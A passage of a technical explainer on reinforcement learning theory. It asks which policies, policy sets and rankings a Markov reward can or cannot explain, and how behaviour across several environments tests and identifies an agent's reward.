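At an optimum, saving a little more must cost as much now as it brings later. The slope of the reward with respect to the next stock is therefore −γ times the value's slope there, and its slope with respect to the present stock is the value's slope at that stock. If we compare the reward's slopes at two points of the cycle, concavity requires D for the two present stocks to be at least γ times D for the two stocks that follow:

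D(1,2) ≥ γD(2,3) and D(2,3) ≥ γD(1,3).

Since x₂ lies between the other two stocks, the differences between x₁ and x₃ are the sums of the smaller differences. It follows by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that

√D(1,3) ≥ √D(1,2) + √D(2,3).

By the first two inequalities, the right side is at least (γ + √γ) · √D(1,3). So γ + √γ can't exceed 1, which gives the limit above. With strict concavity, γ must be strictly below that limit.

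For a cycle between two stocks, the same comparison only requires D(1,2) ≥ γD(1,2), which holds for any discount factor below 1. So a planner who alternates between two stocks could be very patient, unlike one who cycles through three.

The agent that always goes clockwise in the ring has a discount factor of 0.9 and follows a three-period cycle. If the room numbers were amounts of capital and the agent could also choose any amount in between, no strictly concave reward would explain its behavior.

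The length of a period determines how demanding the limit of 0.382 is. If the planner chooses once a year, the limit corresponds to an interest rate of about 162 percent, which few economists would accept. If a period is a generation of 30 years, it corresponds to about 3.3 percent a year, so a three-generation cycle could be optimal for a planner with ordinary patience.

### Which assumption failed?

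Behavior that fails one of these tests did not come from an optimal agent with a reward of the assumed shape. The agent may not be maximizing anything, or it may be maximizing a reward of a different shape. Financial economists call this a joint-hypothesis problem, and philosophers of science call it the Duhem–Quine problem. It is especially difficult here because we can always keep the assumption of optimality by changing the reward's shape, since every policy in a single environment is optimal for some Markov reward if the shape is unrestricted. The warranty on worn engines, the cost (u + 1.5x)² and the reward for clockwise steps all keep optimality in this way. We can just as easily keep the shape and give up optimality by saying that the manager follows a habit.

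Abbring and Daljord's three-state example with the 48 percent shows that the result of a test can depend on the shape assumed for the reward. If the immediate reward for action a is assumed to be the same in the first two states, no discount factor fits the choices. Magnac and Thesmar had proposed a different restriction, which compares taking action a now and action 0 next with taking action 0 both times, followed in either case by optimal choices. The difference in value between these two plans, leaving out the shocks and the option of choosing something else in the second step, must be the same in both states. The same choices fit this restriction with a discount factor of 0.72. An economist who used it would report an agent with a moderate concern for the future, while one who assumed equal rewards would report that the model had failed.

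The models also rest on assumptions unrelated to the shape of the reward. The bus manager's shocks must follow a known distribution, his beliefs about engine wear must be correct, and he must discount each further month by the same factor. Abbring and Daljord mention that studies often reject this kind of discounting in favor of a stronger preference for the present. They conclude that a rejection shows only that at least one of the model's assumptions is false.

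A false restriction can also pass the test. Abbring and Daljord point out that some rewards may satisfy the restriction and fit the data even though the agent's true rewards don't satisfy it. The estimates would then generally be wrong, and no one could detect the error from the data.

To learn more from a failed test, we need separate evidence about the reward. For the bus manager, the garage's accounts could provide it. Abbring and Daljord doubt that running payoffs are equal for bus engines, since this would require costs to stay flat between two mileages. If the accounts showed that new and worn engines cost the same to run and to replace, it would be much harder to explain the difference between 10 and 50 percent by the manager's rewards. His choices would then be evidence against optimality, or against the assumptions about his shocks, beliefs and discounting.

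## Which sets and rankings of policies can no reward produce?

Every deterministic policy is optimal under a reward for taking its actions, but some preferences among several policies fit no Markov reward. In the ring, no Markov reward makes "always clockwise" and "always anticlockwise" better than the other six policies, even if the reward depends on the action. This failure requires no assumption about the reward's shape, but it does require a different kind of data, because someone has to compare whole policies.

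### Sets, rankings and trajectories

Abel and colleagues treat this as a problem of giving instructions. Alice has a task in mind and wants Bob, who maximizes reward, to do it. Abel and colleagues consider three forms her task could take in a finite environment with deterministic policies.

| What Alice specifies | When a reward realizes it |
|---|---|
| A set of acceptable policies | All acceptable policies have the same value from the start state, and every other policy has a lower value |
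| A partial order on policies | For every pair she compares, the values from the start state have the order she gave |
| A partial order on trajectories of N steps | For every pair she compares, the discounted returns over N steps have the order she gave |

The orders are partial because Alice may leave some pairs uncompared. An order lets her tell Bob whether walking into a fire is worse than standing still, which she couldn't do by naming only the best policy. She can also use an order on trajectories to express a fallback, such as reaching the goal within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty.

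In a looser version of the first row, the acceptable policies may differ in value, as long as each is better than every unacceptable one.

### Two preferences that no reward fits

One of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples depends on a state that the agent never reaches. If we compare the ring's eight policies by their values from room 1, the two that move between rooms 1 and 2 have the same value under every Markov reward, because they differ only in room 3. The two that move between rooms 1 and 3 are also tied, because they differ only in room 2. So no Markov reward can produce any of the 40,320 rankings of the eight policies without ties.

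The other counterexample may seem less like a technicality, because its policies behave differently, while the tied policies in the previous one produce the same behavior. An agent starts in the left of two rooms and switches rooms at every step, whatever it does. In each room it presses a red or a green button. Alice wants it to press a different button in each room and doesn't mind which button it presses in which room. Abel and colleagues compare this task to XOR, the "exclusive or" of logic.

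With a discount factor of 0.9, the occupancy measures are as follows.

| Button on the left, on the right | Left, red | Left, green | Right, red | Right, green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 |
| Green, red | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 |
| Red, red | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| Green, green | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 |

The first two rows have the same sum as the last two. Since value is linear in these counts, every reward gives

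V(red, green) + V(green, red) = V(red, red) + V(green, green).

If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger. For the same reason, no reward can produce some rankings of trajectories. The return of a two-step trajectory is the reward for the first press plus 0.9 times the reward for the second, so the four trajectories also form two pairs with equal total returns.

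Abel and colleagues state that XOR fails for every choice of transition probabilities and discount factor. Suppose the buttons do affect where the agent goes, and that red–green is optimal. If green–red is not optimal, we can change one of its buttons without lowering its value. But this gives red–red or green–green, which should both be worse than green–red. If green–red is also optimal, both buttons are optimal in the left room. Then if red–green reaches the right room, green is optimal there, so green–green is optimal too. If red–green never reaches the right room, red–red behaves identically and is therefore also optimal.

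### A free choice from a menu

According to Skalse and Abate, a set of policies can be the optimal set for some reward if and only if one or more actions can be marked as allowed in each state so that the set contains every policy that takes only allowed actions, and no others. This includes policies that choose randomly among the allowed actions.

A reward that penalizes every action not on the menu always produces such a set. Conversely, the optimal policies for any reward form such a set, because the menu in each state consists of the actions with the highest Q*. Those values don't depend on which optimal policy the agent follows, so a best action in one room stays best whatever the agent does in another.

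"Always move in the same direction" breaks this rule. Always going clockwise makes clockwise acceptable in all three rooms, and always going anticlockwise does the same for anticlockwise, so the set would have to include all eight policies. The looser version of the task fails as well. If always going clockwise is best and always going anticlockwise is worse, then switching the anticlockwise policy to clockwise in some one room must improve it, and the result is one of the six unacceptable policies.

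Each room has two actions and therefore three possible menus, so the ring's three rooms allow 27 possible optimal sets. The ring's eight deterministic policies form 255 non-empty sets.

| Policies in the set | Number of such sets | Sets that are optimal for some reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 28 | 12 |
| 3 | 56 | 0 |
| 4 | 70 | 6 |
| 5 to 7 | 92 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

These numbers apply if an optimal policy must choose well in every room. If only the value from room 1 matters, choices in rooms the agent never reaches don't count, and some optimal sets are not free choices from menus. Rewards can then produce only 23 sets, and "always move in the same direction" is still not among them.

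### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

The menu rule covers optimal sets but not rankings or the looser kind of set. For these, Abel and colleagues use linear programs, which maximize a linear quantity under linear constraints. To test a set of acceptable policies, we first compute the occupancy measures. We then look for the reward r that gives the acceptable policies the largest lead, ε:

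maximize ε, subject to

- V_g = V_h for any two acceptable policies g and h
- V_f + ε ≤ V_g for every policy f on the fringe
- −1 ≤ r(s,a) ≤ 1 for every state and action.

All the constraints are linear in r. If the largest ε is positive, the solution is a reward that realizes the task. If the largest ε is zero, no such reward exists. The published algorithm omits the limits on r, but it needs some such limit. Otherwise, doubling a successful reward would double ε, so ε would have no maximum.

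The fringe consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. If every fringe policy has a lower value than the acceptable policies, then so does every other unacceptable policy. This holds because we can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing one state at a time without ever lowering its value. If we start from an acceptable policy, these changes can't lead to an unacceptable one, because the first unacceptable policy we reached would be in the fringe and have a lower value. So the optimal policy we reach is acceptable. If we start from an unacceptable policy, we must pass through the fringe to reach that optimum, so the starting policy's value is also below that of the acceptable policies.

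This saves a lot of work because an environment with 20 states and three actions has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, but each has only 40 neighbors.

In the XOR task, both unacceptable policies are on the fringe. Adding their two constraints gives

V(red, red) + V(green, green) + 2ε ≤ V(red, green) + V(green, red).

The two sums of values are equal, so ε can't be positive, and the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

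For a ranking, each comparison adds one constraint. Computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and the number of comparisons, but a complete ranking of all policies can be very long.

The problem becomes harder if the reward may take only a few values, such as 0 and 1. Abel and colleagues prove that testing whether such a reward can produce a given ranking is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time test would also give polynomial-time methods for many problems that have no known one. Their proof translates a logic puzzle into policy comparisons. An action leads with equal probability to a state that stands for a statement or to one that stands for its negation. Ranking this action strictly between a guaranteed reward of 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 forces exactly one of the two states to have a reward of 1.

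### A proof that no reward exists

Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose solution can prove that a solution to the first is optimal. Here the dual is a search for a mix of acceptable policies with the same occupancy measure as a mix of unacceptable ones. If such mixes exist, they have the same average value under every reward, so the acceptable policies can't all be better than the unacceptable ones. We can check such a proof by addition.

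Each mix in the XOR task gives its two policies equal weight, but the ring needs unequal weights. In the table, paths start in room 1, C means clockwise, A means anticlockwise, and weights are rounded.

| Path | Weight | 1, C | 1, A | 2, C | 2, A | 3, C | 3, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 1, … | 0.500 | 3.69 | 0 | 3.32 | 0 | 2.99 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2, 1, … | 0.500 | 0 | 3.69 | 0 | 2.99 | 0 | 3.32 |
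| **Acceptable mix** | | **1.85** | **1.85** | **1.66** | **1.49** | **1.49** | **1.66** |
| 1, 2, 1, 2, … | 0.315 | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 1, 3, … | 0.315 | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 2, … | 0.185 | 1.00 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 | 0 | 4.26 |
| 1, 3, 2, 3, … | 0.185 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 |
| **Unacceptable mix** | | **1.85** | **1.85** | **1.66** | **1.49** | **1.49** | **1.66** |

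This also rules out any ranking that places "always clockwise" first and "always anticlockwise" second, with the other six below them.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that a proof of this kind exists whenever the looser task fails. Some reward puts all the acceptable policies at or above a threshold and all the unacceptable ones below it if and only if no mix of acceptable policies has the same occupancy measure as a mix of unacceptable ones. This is because each policy is a point whose coordinates are its discounted counts, and a reward with a threshold is a flat surface that has to separate the two groups. Such a surface exists exactly when the regions spanned by the two groups don't meet.

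If the acceptable policies must be exactly tied, their weights in the proof can be negative. Suppose Alice accepts every policy in the two rooms except green–green. A reward of 1 for each red press gives the acceptable policies values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and green–green a value of 0, so the looser task, which doesn't require ties, is possible. But green–green's occupancy measure equals red–green's plus green–red's minus red–red's. Any reward that gives those three policies the same value therefore gives green–green that value too, so no reward can tie them and make green–green worse.

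### Several rewards with limits

Miura also considers tasks with several rewards, in which a policy is acceptable if its total for each reward reaches a given minimum. Two rewards are then enough for the XOR task. One gives 1 for each green press and has a minimum of 2, and the other gives −1 for each green press and has a minimum of −8. Together they require a discounted count of green presses between 2 and 8. The two acceptable policies have counts of 4.74 and 5.26, while the unacceptable ones have 0 and 10.

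The same method works for moving in one direction around the ring, which returns the agent to room 1 every third step and gives a discounted count of 2.99. The count is 4.74 for policies that move back and forth through room 1 and 0 for those that settle into rooms 2 and 3. Requiring a count between 2 and 4 therefore selects only the two acceptable policies out of the eight.

Miura proves that some list of rewards and minimums works for any set of deterministic policies, provided the set never includes one policy and leaves out another with the same occupancy measure. Each deterministic policy is a corner of the region of possible occupancy measures, so one flat surface, given by a reward and its minimum, can separate it from all deterministic policies with different occupancy measures. The number of rewards therefore never has to exceed the number of unacceptable policies. The hypothesis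 that Alice has several rewards with minimums leaves little to test, because it rules out only sets of deterministic policies that violate the occupancy-measure condition.

### How often do random sets fail?

Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of policies in small environments, with 200 sets for each setting. They varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, and the "spread" of the set, which measures how much its policies differ. By default, they used four states, three actions, two acceptable policies, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen transition probabilities.

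In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward that could produce them. More sets passed the looser test than passed the one that requires ties. The share of sets with a reward fell as the number of acceptable policies grew and as those policies became more different from each other.

The menu rule helps explain the effect of spread. An environment with four states and three actions has 81 deterministic policies. If the agent can't avoid any of the states, two policies must differ in exactly one state to be the only optimal ones. Ten percent of pairs differ in exactly one state. If two policies that differ in two states are both optimal, other policies are always optimal too.

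The experiment shows that impossible tasks are not just rare constructions. It doesn't show how often people want such tasks done, because people don't choose their goals by drawing policies at random. Abel and colleagues caution that the trends probably depend on the environments they used.

A second experiment tested a reward produced by the paper's algorithm. The agent moved on a standard four-by-three grid with a goal, a fire and a wall, and slipped sideways 35 percent of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Under both, an agent next to the fire chose a direction that could not lead into it and relied on slipping to make progress. Over 50 runs, a common learning algorithm soon found an acceptable policy with the designed reward. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended up slightly further from the acceptable policies on average. An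 observer who tried only the usual reward might have concluded that no Markov reward could explain this caution.

### Rankings that include random policies

Suppose Alice puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties. If she ranks a finite number of policies, a single reward that gives safety enough weight can reproduce her ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that this no longer works if she ranks all policies, including random ones, unless the two aims are trivial, equivalent or exactly opposed. For any fixed weight, some random policy is only slightly less safe than another but enough faster to earn more reward, even though Alice would rank it lower.

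The proof uses an earlier result by Skalse and colleagues, who showed that if two rewards never rank two policies in strictly opposite orders, then either they give the same ranking of all policies or one of them is trivial. So no reward can keep all the strict preferences of a non-trivial reward while breaking some of its ties.

Skalse and Abate prove that when Alice ranks policies by their totals for several rewards, a single reward can reproduce her ranking only if she is in effect ranking by a weighted sum of those rewards. Apart from special cases, no single reward can reproduce a ranking that gives one reward priority over another, requires a minimum total, or compares policies by their worst total.

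Markov rewards also can't produce some rankings that draw sharp distinctions between policies. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues compare 17 ways of stating a goal by the rankings they allow, and point out that under a Markov reward, a tiny change in a policy can change its value only by a tiny amount. Suppose Alice considers all policies that might ever enter room 3 equally bad, however small the chance, and all others equally good. The bad policies would all need the same value, lower than that of the good ones. But as the chance of entering room 3 shrinks to zero, a bad policy's value approaches that of a good one, so no Markov reward can produce Alice's ranking.

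### Which axiom does XOR violate?

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences rather than policies. They ask what must be true of someone's preferences over histories, and over lotteries between histories, for a Markov reward to represent them. Four of their conditions are the classic axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- Completeness: any two lotteries are comparable.
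- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mix of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These guarantee a utility for each history, but the utility may depend on the history as a whole. A fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference, makes the reward Markov. Let t·A mean that step t happens first and A follows. For each step t there must be a discount γ between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B, these two lotteries are equally good:

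- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ), otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ), otherwise A.

If γ is 1, each lottery is a fair coin toss between A and B, and the person doesn't care which of the two has the extra step in front of it. In terms of utility, the axiom means

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ [u(A) − u(B)].

An earlier step can shrink the difference between two continuations but can't reverse it. If B is the empty history, which has zero utility, this becomes u(t·A) = r(t) + γu(A), where r(t) is the utility of step t alone. That is the usual formula for discounted reward, except that Bowling and colleagues let γ vary from step to step. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when such a reward exists, and have formalized the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

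In the XOR task, Alice prefers green on the right after red on the left, but red on the right after green on the left. Her preference between the same two continuations depends on the first step, which violates the fifth axiom. The four classic axioms alone permit this, because she could give a high utility to any history with two buttons of different colors.

The unreachable room conflicts with a different part of the theory. Bowling and colleagues assume that someone prefers one policy to another only because of the histories they produce. They compare the policies' histories at each length and require the preference to hold from some length onward. Two policies that differ only in a room the agent never enters produce the same histories, so neither can be preferred to the other. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes this assumption as part of the semantics of a goal and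 notes that other ways of linking policies to outcomes have yet to be explored.

This reply identifies what is unusual about Alice's preference, but it doesn't make her irrational, since wanting variety is ordinary. If the state also included the last button pressed, a reward of 1 for switching buttons would represent her preference. A reward for repeating the last direction would do the same for an agent that always moves one way around the ring.

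### When a ranking counts as behavior

Suppose an agent always goes clockwise in some runs and always anticlockwise in others. If both policies are optimal, all eight policies must be, so only a trivial reward fits. But an observer has not seen the agent reject anything, so the agent may be indifferent.

To reveal a strict preference, the agent has to turn down a policy it could have had. An experimenter could offer it two routines at a time and have it carry out the one it picks. In the ring, four such choices are enough:

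- always clockwise over moving between rooms 1 and 2
- always clockwise over going to room 2 and then moving between rooms 2 and 3
- always anticlockwise over moving between rooms 1 and 3
- always anticlockwise over going to room 3 and then moving between rooms 3 and 2.

If we multiply the four differences in value by 0.315, 0.185, 0.315 and 0.185, the products add up to zero under every reward. So either all four pairs are tied or at least one choice was a mistake. If the agent strictly prefers even one of its choices to the alternative, no Markov reward on the rooms and steps explains all four.

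The agent must understand the routines and be unable to switch partway through. The observer must also assume that choosing a routine brings no reward of its own. Otherwise the choice becomes an action in a larger environment, and a reward for that action can explain any choice.

More often, the ranking comes from an overseer who compares pairs of trajectories. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a paper on training AI systems with human feedback, mentions two models of how people make these choices. In one they compare the rewards along the two trajectories, and in the other they compare regret, which measures how far the behavior falls short of the best possible. If only room 2 gives a reward, clockwise steps from room 1 and room 3 both collect nothing at first, but only the step from room 3 is a mistake, so an overseer who judges by regret would prefer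 the step from room 1.

Choosing between the total-reward and regret models affects which reward we infer more than whether one exists. Regret is a sum of gaps, each of which depends only on the state and action. In a known environment, a ranking by regret is therefore also a ranking by total reward, with minus the gap as the reward. So if no Markov reward can explain a ranking of trajectories by total reward, none can explain it by regret either.

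An overseer may also see more than the agent does. Bowling and colleagues treat this case separately and define the reward on what the overseer observes. An overseer who remembers which button the agent pressed last can have a Markov reward for switching buttons, even if the agent's state doesn't include that information. Subramani and colleagues note that many methods learn a reward that depends on a single transition, and so assume that the overseer's goal has this form. If such a method were fitted to XOR-like rankings, it would still return a reward, but that reward would misrank at least one pair of policies.

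## What does behavior across several environments rule out?

A reward that explains an agent's behavior in one environment also predicts what the agent would do in others. If we change where the doors lead and assume that the reward stays the same, it has to make the agent's policies before and after the change optimal, each in its own environment. This can be impossible even if each policy is easy to explain by itself.

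### One reward for every environment

Amin and Singh use "experiment" to mean an environment together with the policy observed in it. For state-only rewards, Ng and Russell's condition turns each experiment into a list of linear inequalities. A reward fits several experiments if it satisfies all of their inequalities, so each new experiment can rule out rewards but never add any. State-action rewards work the same way but have more unknowns.

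Amin and Singh point out that constant rewards stay in the overlap no matter how many experiments we run. The data therefore refute the hypothesis only if they rule out every non-trivial reward.

A reward can be trivial in one environment and not in another, so excluding constant rewards isn't enough. In the ring, a reward of 0.9 for turning toward room 2 and −1 for leaving room 2 is trivial, because the two cancel. If we rewire room 1 so that its clockwise door leads to room 3, that step still brings 0.9, but the penalty no longer follows. This reward might explain the agent's behavior after the rewiring, but it explains nothing about its behavior before. An observer should therefore require the reward to be non-trivial in every environment, or require every observed choice to be strictly best.

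Amin and Singh give an example with a maze. An agent takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. Only x may give a reward, or another square, y, may give a smaller one. To find out, the experimenter moves the walls. Assume that the agent stays on the square it chooses, that no squares other than x and y give a reward, and that the discount factor is 0.8. Suppose the agent now goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. Then y is worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21 percent, of x. If, in another maze, the agent goes to x when x is 12 steps away and y is still 4, then y is worth at most 0.8⁸, or 17 percent, of x. No positive rewards for x and y satisfy both conditions, although either choice alone would be easy to explain.

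### Swapping the buttons

An agent moves between a left and a right room, each with a red and a green button. Under the first wiring, red keeps the agent where it is and green sends it to the other room. The second wiring swaps these effects. Under both wirings, the agent presses red in the left room and green in the right room.

Under the first wiring, the agent stays in the left room and leaves the right one. If the reward depends only on the room, the left room's reward must be at least as high as the right's. Under the second wiring, the agent leaves the left room and stays in the right one, so the right room's reward must be at least as high as the left's. Only a constant reward fits both policies, although a reward of 1 for the left room alone strictly rationalizes the first policy and a reward of 1 for the right room alone strictly rationalizes the second.

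A state-action reward of 1 for pressing red on the left or green on the right fits both. If an agent's policy is the same in every environment, its behavior can never rule out state-action rewards, because rewarding the observed actions explains the behavior wherever those actions lead.

Abel and colleagues use much the same example to prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that suits both. Alice therefore has to know which environment Bob will be in before she chooses his reward. Their proof covers rewards that depend only on the state, but they suspect that similar counterexamples exist for the other forms.

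Sometimes no single reward produces a ranking of policies in two environments, even though each environment has a reward that does. In the XOR environment, the agent switches rooms at every step whichever button it presses. Suppose Alice ranks pressing red in both rooms first, the two policies that press different buttons joint second, and pressing green in both rooms last. Let A be the reward for red minus the reward for green in the left room, and let B be the same difference in the right room. The tie requires A = γB. With a discount factor of 0.9, any reward with A = 0.9 and B = 1 produces the ranking, and with a discount factor of 0.5, any reward with A = 0.5 and B = 1 does. For one reward to satisfy the tie at both discount factors, A and B would have to be zero, which ties all four policies. A transition reward fails too, because the agent makes the same transitions in both environments.

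Abel and colleagues test whether one reward suits a task in several environments by combining the linear constraints from every environment into a single linear program with one shared unknown reward. This still takes polynomial time.

### Two actions with the same result

An agent that changes its behavior can refute state-action rewards too. Suppose it chooses between actions a and b in state s. In the first environment, both actions lead to a final state X, and the agent strictly prefers a. In the second, both lead to a final state Y, and it strictly prefers b. The action values in the first environment are

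Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γV(X) and Q*(s,b) = r(s,b) + γV(X).

The second terms are equal and cancel, so a strict preference for a means r(s,a) > r(s,b). In the second environment, V(Y) replaces V(X) and cancels in the same way, so the preference for b means r(s,b) > r(s,a). No state-action reward can satisfy both inequalities.

A transition reward can explain choosing a in state s when both actions lead to X, and b when both lead to Y. For example, r(s,a,X) and r(s,b,Y) can be 1, while r(s,b,X) and r(s,a,Y) are 0. As Skalse and colleagues note, changing the reward for a transition that can't happen in an environment never affects behavior there, so the choice made when both actions lead to X doesn't constrain the rewards for going to Y.

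Such preferences make sense. Someone might cycle when the office is the only place they can go, but drive when the supermarket is the only option, because they will have shopping to carry. For this person, "driving from home to the supermarket" has a single value, but "driving from home" does not, because its value depends on the destination.

Transition rewards have limits as well. Suppose both actions lead to X with probability p and to Y otherwise. The advantage of a over b is then

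p[r(s,a,X) − r(s,b,X)] + (1 − p)[r(s,a,Y) − r(s,b,Y)].

This is a straight line in p, so it can change sign at most once. No Markov reward can therefore explain an agent that strictly prefers a when p is 0, b when p is one half, and a again when p is 1.

| What the reward may depend on | Strict choices it allows as p rises from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| State | None, since the agent must be indifferent |
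| State and action | The same action throughout |
| Transition | At most one change of action |

Other changes to the environment should make no difference. If we rewire a room that the agent can't reach from s, everything that could follow from either action stays the same. None of the three forms of reward can explain an agent that switches from strictly preferring a to strictly preferring b after such a change.

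### Agents that choose at random

For an agent with an entropy bonus, many rewards fit any one policy, one for each choice of state values v. With two environments, the reward implied by the first policy has to equal the reward implied by the second, for every state and action:

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ Σ P₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ Σ P₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′).

The observer knows the policies and the transition probabilities, so only the values v₁ and v₂ are unknown. The equations still hold if we add a constant to both. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if no other change to the values preserves the equations. They prove in Theorem 2 that, for such environments, either no reward explains both policies or the reward is fixed up to a constant.

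The two wirings are value-distinguishing, and they show what can go wrong. Let λ = 1, and let D be how much more red pays than green in a given room. Under the first wiring, the log-odds of pressing red are

- D(left) + γ[V(left) − V(right)] in the left room
- D(right) + γ[V(right) − V(left)] in the right room.

If we add these, the future values cancel and only D(left) + D(right) remains. They also cancel under the second wiring, although V is different there. So the product of the odds of pressing red in the two rooms must be the same under both wirings.

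Suppose that under the first wiring, the agent presses red 80 percent of the time on the left and 50 percent on the right. Its odds of pressing red are then 4 on the left and 1 on the right, and their product is 4. The table shows two ways it might behave under the second wiring.

| Red on the left | Red on the right | Product of odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 4 | One reward, up to a constant |
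| 50% | 50% | 1 | No reward |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward in the first row is 1.46 for red and 0.97 for green on the left, and 0.89 for red and 0 for green on the right. These rewards predict exactly how often the agent should press each button under any further wiring. For example, if neither button moved the agent, it should press red 62 percent of the time on the left and 71 percent on the right.

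Changing only the discount factor can also work. An experimenter can imitate a lower discount factor by ending the run with a fixed probability at each step. In the ring, the future values cancel when we add the log-odds of going clockwise in all three rooms. The agent that goes clockwise 80 percent of the time in every room has odds of 4 in each, and the product of the three is 64. Its probabilities may change when it becomes less patient, but the product must remain 64.

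Researchers who infer rewards often skip this test. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rolland, Viano and colleagues assume that the agents they observe share a reward, which guarantees that their equations have a solution. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bayesian Stopping Time* (2020) first checks whether one decision maker's choices in several environments are consistent with optimality, and estimates costs only if they are. Its agents gather evidence that the analyst doesn't see and decide when to stop. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers a similar question about how often an agent takes each action in several environments.

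### How many restrictions are there?

With n states and k actions, there are nk equations and 2n unknown values. Rolland and colleagues write the coefficients as a matrix with nk rows and 2n columns. Its rank, the number of linearly independent columns, is at most 2n − 1, because adding the same constant to all the values doesn't affect the equations. They prove that the two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. This condition is equivalent to Cao and colleagues' but easier to check by computer.

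The rank also tells us how much the hypothesis forbids. Once we have eliminated the unknown values, nk minus the rank equations remain, and these involve only the observed probabilities. The number of restrictions is therefore at least

nk − (2n − 1) = n(k − 2) + 1.

We can check this with a second count. Two policies have 2n(k − 1) independent probabilities. A reward has nk numbers, but adding a constant to all of them changes neither policy, so at most nk − 1 of them matter. The difference is again n(k − 2) + 1.

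| | General case | 2 states, 2 actions | 3 states, 3 actions | 18 states, 5 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent probabilities | 2n(k − 1) | 4 | 12 | 144 |
| Reward numbers that matter | nk − 1 | 3 | 8 | 89 |
| Restrictions | n(k − 2) + 1 | 1 | 4 | 55 |

In the two-room case, the only restriction is on the product of the odds. The last column matches an experiment by Rolland and colleagues with random transition probabilities. In all 100 trials, the rank was 35, the highest possible for 18 states.

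Each restriction is an equation, so a randomly chosen pair of policies would almost certainly violate it. For exact maximizers, the restrictions are inequalities, which many pairs of policies satisfy.

The formula gives a minimum because more similar environments impose more restrictions. If the two environments are identical, the rank is only n and there are n(k − 1) restrictions, just enough to force the second policy to equal the first. The second policy then provides no new information about the reward. With three states and three actions, there are six restrictions in this case instead of four.

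A less extreme case is a model of a firm that Rolland and colleagues studied, with 400 states and 20 levels of investment. The state includes the firm's productivity, which fluctuates whatever the firm does, and the two versions of the model differed in how much it fluctuated. The rank was 552, well short of the 799 needed to fix the reward, so there were 7,448 restrictions rather than the minimum of 7,201.

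We couldn't identify the firm's reward however many such environments we observed. If we pay the firm a bonus that depends only on productivity, every policy gains the same amount, because the firm can't influence productivity. The bonus never changes the firm's behavior, so we can't detect it by observing that behavior. The hypothesis is still testable, though. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which every reward that fits two environments predicts the same policy in a third, and the condition held for a third version with much larger fluctuations. If the firm followed a different policy there, that would rule out every reward that fits the first two environments.

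### Learning a reward and testing it

The environments that best reveal an agent's reward can be the worst for testing whether it has one at all. Amin and Singh describe an efficient search for an experimenter who can set the transitions freely. To compare two states, the experimenter lets the agent either stay in one or move to the other. Many pairs can be tested at once, and successive rounds find the best and worst states. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble on the best and worst states. Each round adjusts the odds of the gamble, which halves the uncertainty about every remaining state's reward. For 100 states, about seven rounds find the best state, seven more find the worst, and ten more place every other state's reward to within a thousandth of the range.

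This search would also return a reward for an agent that chose by tossing coins. The experimenter picks each gamble so that either answer is consistent with the earlier answers, and never checks the gambles against the comparisons from the first rounds. To make the search a test, the experimenter would have to add environments in which the reward found so far already predicts the choice.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) present a method that cycles through a fixed set of environments, then repeatedly picks the one likely to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. This uses a human demonstrator's time sensibly if a reward exists, which they assume. Someone who doubts this would use some of the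 demonstrations to test environments where the prediction is already firm.

Rolland and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows when such predictions become possible. An agent moved around a grid while wind from varying directions pushed it. Observing the agent in four environments with different winds didn't identify a single reward, and adding more environments didn't narrow the possibilities further. But after four, all the remaining rewards predicted the same policy under any other wind pattern, so a fifth environment would only have tested that prediction.

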